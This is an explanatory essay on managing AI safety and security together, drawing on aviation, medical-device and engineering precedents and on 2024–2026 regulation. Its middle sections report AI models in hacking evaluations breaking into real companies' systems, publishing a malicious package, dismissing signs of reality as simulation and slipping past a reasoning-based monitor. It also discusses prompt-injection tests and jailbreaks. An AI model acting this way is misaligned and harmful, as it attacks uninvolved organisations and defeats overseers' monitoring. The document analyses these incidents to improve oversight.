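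Cockpit doors have to serve both safety and security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US regulators required doors that resist forced entry and gunfire, and they put the requirement in the airworthiness rules, which also cover wings and engines. But a locked door creates a safety problem, because the crew must be able to get in if the pilots collapse. Airbus's design therefore let a crew member outside enter an emergency code. A pilot inside could override the code and keep the door locked, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal it.

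On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used that lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door's designers had considered both accidents and adversaries, so a plan that named safety and security would have passed the test that Qi and colleagues propose. But their threat model was weak because it assumed any adversary would be outside the cockpit. In response, European regulators recommended that two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times, and later allowed airlines to use other precautions if they assessed the risk.

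### Medical devices

The medical case is the closest to the argument about AI, because one regulator was responsible throughout. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to analyse risks when they designed a device. In 2014 it issued guidance asking them to consider cybersecurity as part of that work, by identifying what an attacker might target and how patients could suffer. The FDA had published shorter guidance in 2005 on networked devices that used off-the-shelf software, so Qi and colleagues go a little too far when they infer from the 2014 guidance that manufacturers had not previously considered security in their risk assessments. Still, a general duty to analyse risk does not seem to have been enough to make manufacturers plan for attackers.

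A security flaw in a medical device can endanger the patient. Many pacemakers communicate by radio so that doctors can check and adjust them without surgery. In August 2017 the FDA warned that someone nearby with commercially available equipment could exploit flaws in pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, to drain the battery or change the heart's pacing. The flaws affected about 465,000 devices in the United States. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

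Abbott's fix was a software update that patients had to get at a clinic, and it carried its own risk. In earlier updates, about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 14. A security team considering only the flaw would want to update every pacemaker immediately, while a safety team considering only the failure rate might prefer to wait. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit, and did not recommend removing the devices.

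The 2014 guidance was not binding, but Congress made security a legal duty in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The requirement applies to new applications for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and it must supply updates, urgently if a flaw could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components, so that hospitals can tell which devices contain a widely used component when someone finds a flaw in it.

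This is good evidence for Qi and colleagues' recommendation, because the agency, the industry and the patients stayed the same while the rules began to explicitly require manufacturers to plan for adversaries. But the law did more than add a label. It also gave the FDA grounds to refuse an application and specified work that continues after approval. There is less evidence that it has protected patients, because attacks on implanted devices were already extremely rare. The law also does little for older equipment, which may stay in hospitals for many years.

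### One analysis for both

Engineers have tried to combine safety and security in their methods as well as their rules. A well-known example is STPA-Sec, a security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for safety. William Young and Leveson described it in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), objecting that security analysts usually begin with possible attackers and work forwards to the damage. STPA-Sec works backwards from the damage instead.

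A hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, can illustrate the steps. The analysts first list the unacceptable losses, such as a patient's death. They then identify system conditions that could lead to each loss, such as the pump delivering the drug faster than the patient can tolerate.

Next the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the system. A nurse sets the dose, the pump's software drives the motor, and a sensor reports the flow. A hospital server sends the pump its dose limits. The analysts then ask how each command could be dangerous. A command can do harm if it is missing when the patient needs it, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. For example, "Run the motor" is dangerous if it continues after the patient has had the full dose.

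The analysts then ask what could cause the dangerous command, considering accidents and attacks together. The nurse might type 10 instead of 1.0, or the sensor might fail. An intruder might raise the limits on the server or feed the software false readings. Finally, the analysts write requirements that prevent the dangerous command whatever its cause. For example, a mechanical limit on the motor's speed would protect the patient from at least the fastest overdoses, whether a typing error or an intruder caused them.

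This order of work lets analysts forbid a command without knowing the motive behind it. That avoids the difficulty that arose with pranksters and chatbots, where the developer cannot tell an attacker's input from a casual user's. However, the method does not show how difficult each attack would be, which matters to a hospital that can afford only some of the repairs. It is also less suited to protecting confidentiality, since an intruder who copies patients' records may never make the pump do anything dangerous.

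In *STPA-SafeSec* (2017), Ivo Friedberg and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps. They linked the control diagram to the computers and network connections where vulnerabilities are found. They then applied the method to part of a power grid and showed how particular security flaws could affect the grid's safety. Like much of the evidence for such methods, this is a worked example by the method's designers. It shows that a combined analysis is possible, but a fair test would involve giving the same system to separate safety and security teams and comparing what each group found.

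### Where the comparison breaks down

Qi and colleagues expect some readers to reject analogies between AI and older industries. They answer that agencies already draw them, since the US standards institute tells developers to learn from transport and healthcare. This is a reason to study the analogy, but agencies may be wrong about which lessons apply to AI.

The older methods depend on knowing what a system is for. The FDA judges an infusion pump by its intended use, and an aircraft's manual sets limits on its speed and weight. A general-purpose model may help with both a tax return and a chemistry experiment, so its developer can't complete the list of losses that STPA-Sec starts with. Commands are also harder to analyze. An engineer can list and restrict an agent's commands for sending emails or deleting files, but a chatbot's only action may be to produce text, and the same paragraph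 can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

AI failures are also hard to count. People notice when an airliner crashes, and airlines know how many hours their planes have flown. But someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never learn that it was wrong, and the developer may never hear about it. It is also unclear what to measure failures against, because a failure rate per conversation gives a joke the same weight as a question about an overdose.

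Attackers also face different obstacles. A group that storms a nuclear plant has to travel there and may die in the attempt, so a government can reasonably plan for a certain number of armed people. Someone who attacks a chatbot from home with a script faces no comparable limits. Fixing an AI model is also less certain than fixing a medical device. A manufacturer can often correct a faulty line of code, but training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave a slightly different one working.

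## What would joint risk management change in practice?

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues sets out principles for what a risk plan should cover, but it gives fewer instructions than an engineering method such as STPA-Sec. It does not specify who writes the plan, how much testing is enough, or who decides when safety and security staff disagree. Its argument implies six changes to ordinary practice. The principle behind each change is in the paper, but most of the detail about how to carry it out comes from later work or from what security engineers already did.

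In a hypothetical case, a housing association wants an AI agent to read tenants' emails, sort the repair requests and send out contractors. The agent can look up the buildings' door codes because the contractors need them to get in.

### Six changes to one plan

Qi and colleagues want the plan's scope to include both safety and security as objectives. Under safety, the association would list harms to tenants, such as the agent treating a gas leak as a routine job. Under security, it would list what an outsider might steal or tamper with, such as the door codes. Somebody then has to look for failures that don't fit neatly into either list, such as a programming mistake that sends one tenant's code to another. Qi and colleagues do not ask for a named owner for each risk, but a working plan would need one.

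The paper's most specific recommendation is that red teams state their threat model, because early testers of language models rarely tried the attacks that security researchers were using. For one test, the association might record that the attacker is a tenant who has an ordinary email account, knows that an AI reads the messages, and wants a neighbour's door code. A good result would not show whether the system could withstand a contractor with a login, so the association would need to test that separately.

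The paper also asks assessors to judge ordinary use and attacks separately. Suppose the association tests the agent on 980 ordinary emails and 20 that contain hidden instructions. The agent handles 970 of the ordinary emails and five of the attacks correctly. Its combined score would be a reassuring 97.5%, but the manager responsible for the doors would want to see the separate scores, which would be 99% for ordinary emails and only 25% for attacks.

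Security engineers usually begin by listing assets, the things worth protecting. Qi and colleagues in effect add safeguards, such as a model's refusals, to that list. The association might have a rule that forwards every email mentioning gas to an emergency line. If it treats the rule as an asset, it will record who may change the rule and test it after every update. These measures are standard security practice, though the paper does not spell them out. They also help without an attacker, since a supplier's update could disable the rule by mistake.

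Where failure would be catastrophic, Qi and colleagues want security strong enough to keep the harm within bounds even in the worst case. They do not define "catastrophic" or describe a method. A simple inequality helps to explain what the principle demands:

$$\sum_{a\in A}p(a)\,h(a)\;\leq\;\max_{a\in A}h(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent at some step, $p(a)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$, and $h(a)$ is the harm that action would cause. The left side is the expected harm, and the right side is the harm from the worst action available. Training the agent to behave better makes harmful actions less likely, which reduces the left side but not the right. An attacker who finds an email that works can still make a very unlikely action happen. To lower the right side, the association has to remove actions from $A$. If a staff member hands out the door codes instead,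 the agent cannot reveal them however badly it fails, although repairs will take longer to arrange.

The last change is in who does the assessment. Qi and colleagues observe that safety work often needs people who understand how society uses a system, while security work needs people practised in thinking like an attacker. They do not say who should sit on an assessment team. The association would want both a gas engineer, who knows that tenants may report a leak as a funny smell, and a security tester, who knows where attackers hide instructions, because each would probably leave out the other's test.

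### Merging the red teams

Later work on red teaming is more definite about how to combine the two kinds of staff. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming and that the two should merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity ones. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers covered planning before the test, scanning for ways in, or attacks on the conventional software around the model. Published papers may be a poor guide to what commercial teams do.

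Sinha and colleagues want teams to test whole systems, because a chatbot or an agent is a model inside many layers of ordinary software and an attacker will target the weakest part. Parts that are secure separately can be vulnerable in combination, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. They therefore recommend designs that do not depend on the model resisting every attack. Keeping the door codes away from the repairs agent is one such design.

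AI testers would gain several established procedures from a merger. One is the rules of engagement, a document agreed before a test that sets out what the testers may attack and how. Another is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and the two agree when to publish. Disclosure needs some adaptation for AI because many of the best-known flaws in AI models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a flaw as a class, recording each working attack under it separately, and allowing more time before publication.

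Cybersecurity teams would learn to test software that may behave differently each time they run it. They would also call in outside specialists, such as psychologists for harms to mental health and chemists for weapons. Sinha and colleagues also consider the testers' welfare, since people who spend their days provoking a model may have to read disturbing material.

This proposal, like that of Qi and colleagues, calls for explicit threat models and expertise in both safety and security. It also specifies stages of work and makes cybersecurity the parent field, which Qi and colleagues never do. Critics of that arrangement say that AI differs in kind from other software, and that forcing it into cybersecurity procedures could hold back a fast-changing field. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness is in the AI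 or the software.

That answer is convincing for attacks but weaker for failures with no attacker, such as a misfiled gas leak, because red teams work by imitating an adversary. The housing association would still need ordinary testing by people who know about gas.

Sinha and colleagues also briefly mention a case that fits neither field well, in which the adversary is the software itself. Their 2025 view that misaligned systems, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios was out of date by the following summer.

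### The 2026 intrusions

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common test, "capture the flag", testers hide a piece of information on a computer in a simulated network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking such a test had broken out of a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

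A fourth incident came to light in August, in records the first search had missed. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four incidents but examines the fourth in less depth. By then, Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

All four happened in tests built by one evaluation company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They did not say which systems were in or out of bounds. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, as developers usually do when they want to measure what a model can do unaided. Three different models behaved differently when they met real systems:

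| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
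| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided at first that it was using a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |

Other developers had used the same tests. In August, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's systems, and had promised a full account once it had the facts. A Meta spokesperson quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had also been involved.

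Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used publicly exposed credentials in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google said that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). It had not thought public disclosure necessary (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

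### What a safety review finds

To find out whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was, Anthropic's investigators showed each piece of evidence it had received during the incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote between actions had clearly treated new evidence as real only about 1% of the time. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, but once it was pursuing its goal, it mostly explained the evidence away or ignored the question of whether it was real.

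The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with small changes. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the test environment hardly changed, at about 45%. Telling the model bluntly that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it still searched for a simulated way of doing the same thing.

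Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Some of its methods are uncertain, because the answers changed with the wording of the questions and other AI models did much of the grading. The comparisons between versions of a replay are the most reliable part.

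The review also covered an earlier training decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Employees found the other version more usable, and alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, so Anthropic released the more usable one. Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake that probably made the model worse.

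These findings changed Anthropic's assessment. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

A single decision to stop is weak evidence of how a model will usually behave. Anthropic's research model stopped, but in most replays from the same incident it carried on with the attack. Gemini's decision to stop therefore gives only limited support to Google's conclusion that the model was not misaligned, though that conclusion may be right.

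### What a security review finds

Studying the model's reasoning would not have closed the internet connection. A security reviewer would ask who had checked that the test environment was sealed, and it seems each side relied on the other to check. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations about tests that normally used the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to human error. Irregular's engineers had checked that the fictional company did not exist, but missed a little-known web domain.

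The reviewer would also treat the outside companies as victims of a breach. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the organisations three days later. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the incidents. Irregular now wants developers and testers to agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident, since the transcripts are the main evidence and may contain a victim's data.

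*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security programme that Anthropic had already begun in April. The programme moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic concedes that it did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". As in the nuclear industry, naming security as an objective was not enough. A plan also has to list every place where the model runs, including other people's computers.

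Closer monitoring might have caught the intrusions while they were happening. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised the companies had not been watching their models in real time. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample was unlikely to include any of the six bad runs among the 141,006 transcripts. For a random sample of 1,000, the chance would have been about 4%.

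Irregular's defence is that the monitoring is hard. In a hacking test, nearly everything the model does looks like an attack, because the testers asked for attacks. Anthropic later ran its ordinary hacking classifiers over the transcripts of the first three incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each, including many from before the model had reached the internet. An alarm that goes off throughout every test doesn't help the people running it. A monitor needs to detect actions that affect computers outside the test, which it can do only if someone has told it which computers are part of the test.

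### What falls between the two

Some of the faults lay in how the model and its environment interacted. One example is the statement that Claude had no internet access. A security reviewer would check whether the statement was true, and a safety reviewer would study how the model behaved after reading it. Somebody also needed to ask what the model would do if the statement were false. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. The statement may have made that conclusion easier to reach.

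Anthropic now asks testers to state which targets are in bounds and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. Sinha and colleagues recommended similar rules of engagement, but these must now bind the software as well as the testers.

Written rules have a limited effect on a model in the middle of a task. When investigators inserted a reminder to attack only the named targets immediately before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When it took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The runs in the incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule given at the start could easily lose its effect. These results are a good reason both to train the model to keep following the rule, as a safety team might, and to add a barrier that works even if the model doesn't follow it, as a security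 team would prefer.

Monitoring raised a similar problem. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the old transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor therefore judged that nothing real was at risk. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

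The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A security engineer might conclude that monitors should ignore what a model writes about itself, but that would have missed this case. A monitor that checked each transcript twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, would probably have caught all three of the incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Designing such a monitor requires knowing both that a model's reasoning is useful evidence and that it can mislead.

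The difficulty of the task mattered too. Several of the models looked elsewhere after they failed to reach the simulated target. A test engineer would see an offline target as a wasted run, but someone who studies reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to earn a high score, would recognise that an impossible task pushes a model to break rules. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. It has since built one, in which an automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The provocation probably inflates all three figures, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is large.

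Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a competent security check could have found that they were not. These four cases alone would therefore give only modest support for a joint review, and any review is easier to design in hindsight.

Two related cases strengthen the argument for managing safety and security together. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which an AI agent got out through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the settings would not have prevented that. At the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a security reviewer would have found no unintended access to close. Neither case had a working barrier, so a great deal depended on how the model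 behaved.

### When the AI system is the intruder

The incidents are a hard test for Qi and colleagues' framework. They define security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, and no outsider attacked Claude. By that definition the intrusions were safety failures, because Claude harmed the world around it. But for the companies whose databases Claude entered, the intrusions were security breaches in the ordinary sense. Qi and colleagues define security only from the point of view of the AI system's owner.

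The closest entry in the paper is "controllable autonomy", which appears under safe operation on the safety list. It means that operators should consider carefully whether they can keep control of an agent before giving it more freedom. Qi and colleagues had in mind systems that resist being switched off or gather power to complete their tasks, and in 2024 they described such risks as speculative and futuristic. Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale when it tried to obtain money and accounts it needed for the exercise. The paper anticipated this danger, but it listed the remedy under safe operation and did not connect it with the security methods discussed a page later.

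The distinction between accidents and adversaries is harder to apply. The open connection was an accident, and nobody involved wished the victims any harm. Yet the models behaved like attackers, trying one route after another and adapting when something blocked them. An agent that searches for solutions will find the rare opening, so worst-case planning suits it even if it has no hostile purpose. Irregular's engineers thought that the set $A$ in the earlier inequality contained only actions against simulated computers, but it also included actions against any poorly protected system on the internet.

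*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares a misaligned system with one that an enemy has compromised. A compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools can detect or limit both. A company that finds an AI agent in its database may be unable to tell whether the agent is misaligned or compromised, and would want to shut it out in either case.

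The differences matter when a team investigates an incident. Misalignment can arise in training without an attacker, so there may be no intruder to expel or stolen password to change. It can also stay hidden in tests, because a system that has learned the wrong goal may do the right thing until circumstances change. CNAS gives the example of a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far right. The agent seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A security team that investigated only compromise would find no attacker and might close the case.

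CNAS also warns that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable, whereas greater ability usually fixes plain incompetence. Anthropic's simulated exercise partly supports this. The share of runs with severe harm rose from 21% for the older Opus 4.6 to 82% for Mythos 5, then fell to about a third for the next two models. Capability did not fall over the same period, so training appears to explain the drop. This is consistent with CNAS's observation that developers' countermeasures sometimes keep pace with their models and sometimes lag behind.

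Security engineers already use the term "insider threat" for trusted people who misuse their access, and Sinha and colleagues see a parallel with misaligned software. Like an insider, an agent holds real credentials and works inside the defences. But the two differ in motive and in whom they harm. Investigators look for resentful or indebted employees, and no comparable sign would have singled out Mythos 5, which was working hard at its assigned job. Insiders also usually harm their employer, while these models harmed strangers. Irregular reports from experience that most tools protect an organisation from outsiders, and sometimes from its own staff, but few protect everyone else from a capable automated system inside it.

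A joint plan would therefore need to ask whose systems an AI system could break into and what would stop it, which Qi and colleagues' definitions leave out. Anthropic has begun to ask this of the organisations that test its models. Before a series of runs, it wants them to have the model itself try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. During the runs, a monitor given the permitted targets should end the exercise as soon as the model goes beyond them.

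These precautions can slow testing and make it less realistic. Irregular often has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a release, and it argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. A model tested on a sealed network may look less dangerous than it is, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards. Anthropic now isolates tests by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will first work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

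## Have governments brought the two together?

Since May 2024, governments have renamed two AI institutes and passed several laws relevant to Qi and colleagues' advice. The governments had their own reasons, and others had made similar proposals before the paper, so a policy that matches the paper's advice was not necessarily influenced by it.

### Two institutes with new names

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle, the technology secretary, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons, hack computers or commit fraud. He added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in the same department.

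Ministers said the institute's work would continue as before. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Kyle as insisting that the work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security from the start, but this was only partly true. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had asked it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

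Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had promised to deal with bias through its own institute and now had no clear plan for doing so. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the renamed government institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear such systems before they were ready. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these systems and extract sensitive data from them, so Khlaaf wanted evaluators free from the influence of industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic along with its institute's new name.

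The meaning of "security" had also changed. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that their definitions were compatible with those the institute then used, in which security meant protecting AI systems from attack. In Kyle's letter it mostly means protecting the country from criminals and hostile states. Qi and colleagues count preventing crimes against outsiders as a safety aim, so by their definitions the UK narrowed its safety work rather than replacing it with security. It kept the work that involves adversaries and dropped work on bias, which usually arises without one.

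It was less clear whether the institute's remit included harm from misbehaving models. Meyer thought the institute no longer appeared concerned with AI running amok. But Kyle's letter, written ten days after the announcement, acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute has since worked on such risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced systems follow human intentions. It also tests how well safeguards resist jailbreaks and whether agents can escape human control, and it has studied people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which has little to do with national security.

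The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to develop voluntary standards, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for backdoors in foreign systems. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published that February, Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, had already worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

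CAISI still does work that Qi and colleagues would recognise as covering both safety and security. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including a test of how well their safety measures held up under attack. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which is close to free speech, a subject the UK had ruled out. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Its questions covered both hidden instructions from attackers and agents that pursue the wrong goal when nobody has attacked them.

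Both institutes therefore still work on accidents and adversaries, although the British institute's name suggests that it protects computers and the American one's suggests that it promotes business.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act covers both safety and security. It places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four such duties: to evaluate the models, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure digitally and physically.

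In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice with a Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts had drafted to explain how developers could meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, as with the later code on marking, but it helps a developer show that it complies. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign the code.

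The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, has ten commitments. Commitment 5 requires safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, and limits on who may use a model, to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. This is very close to what Qi and colleagues asked for, since it treats a refusal as something the developer has to defend.

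Commitment 6 covers protection of the model itself against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each developer must list the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and a team of roughly ten experienced outside professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with good equipment but no existing access. Governments similarly define the attackers that nuclear plants must withstand, but here the developer may choose which further attackers, such as foreign states, to plan for. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

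Qi and colleagues class jailbreaks as a security problem, but the code puts them under safety and uses "security" mostly for theft and intrusion. The difference is harmless because the code covers each problem under one heading or the other, and developers have to address both.

Risk assessment links the two commitments. Developers must consider at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, they identify sources of risk, including the model's own tendencies, such as misalignment, and its exposure to attack, such as how easily it could be stolen. They then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a margin in case somebody gets round the safeguards or the model subverts them.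 If the risk is too high, they add safety measures, security measures or both, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

A made-up example shows why a single decision is useful. Suppose that, over a year, criminals have a 2% chance of getting dangerous help from a model through a jailbreak, and a 20% chance of getting it by stealing the model and running it without filters. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

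$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.20)=0.216$$

or 21.6%. Perfect safeguards against jailbreaks would reduce this only to 20%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 11.8%. A safety team that looked only at jailbreaks might spend another year on the 2%. The code does not prescribe this calculation, but a developer that has to justify the total risk would find it hard to overlook the theft.

The code also goes further than the paper on responsibility. Developers must assign each part of risk management to particular people. If a developer follows the code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors the risks may not also run research or product development.

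Its coverage is narrow, however. The chapter's chairs assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk. The commitments concern models, not the products that other businesses build on them, so the housing association with its repairs agent would have no duties under this chapter. A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and links safety and security even more closely. The AI Office (2025), the Commission department that supervises advanced models, explained in a presentation on the Act that a high-risk system without adequate cybersecurity is by definition unsafe.

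CSET judged the chapter much more rigorous than the companies' existing practice but criticised how little the public would see of developers' reports. Developers send full reports to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only when that helps to manage systemic risk. They also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, though they must do so in advance.

### What developers must report

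A law's definition of a reportable incident is a good test of whether it covers both safety and security, because the definition determines which events count. Under the European code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which covers copying by an intruder or by the model itself. A developer that finds its weights on someone else's server can therefore report the breach before it knows whether a thief or a misaligned model copied them. Developers have two days to report if their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

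California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also covers both objectives but treats them unequally. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The plan must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that such a model evades human oversight.

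In California, theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable without any injury, if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The rule on theft is hard to defend on security grounds. Once a criminal group has copied the weights, nobody can take them back, and the first injury may come months later. Qi and colleagues count the theft itself as a failure, but California's definition covers it only after it has become a safety failure, when it is too late for the state to prepare. The intrusions by Claude in 2026 apparently would not have been reportable under these definitions either, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt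 to deceive it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began with a broader rule. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 counted the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that largely replaced its definitions with California's but kept New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

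| | EU code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft of model weights** | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Broadly as in California |
| **Harmful behaviour by the model** | Reportable if it causes a serious breach or other serious harm | Reportable if loss of control causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly as in California |
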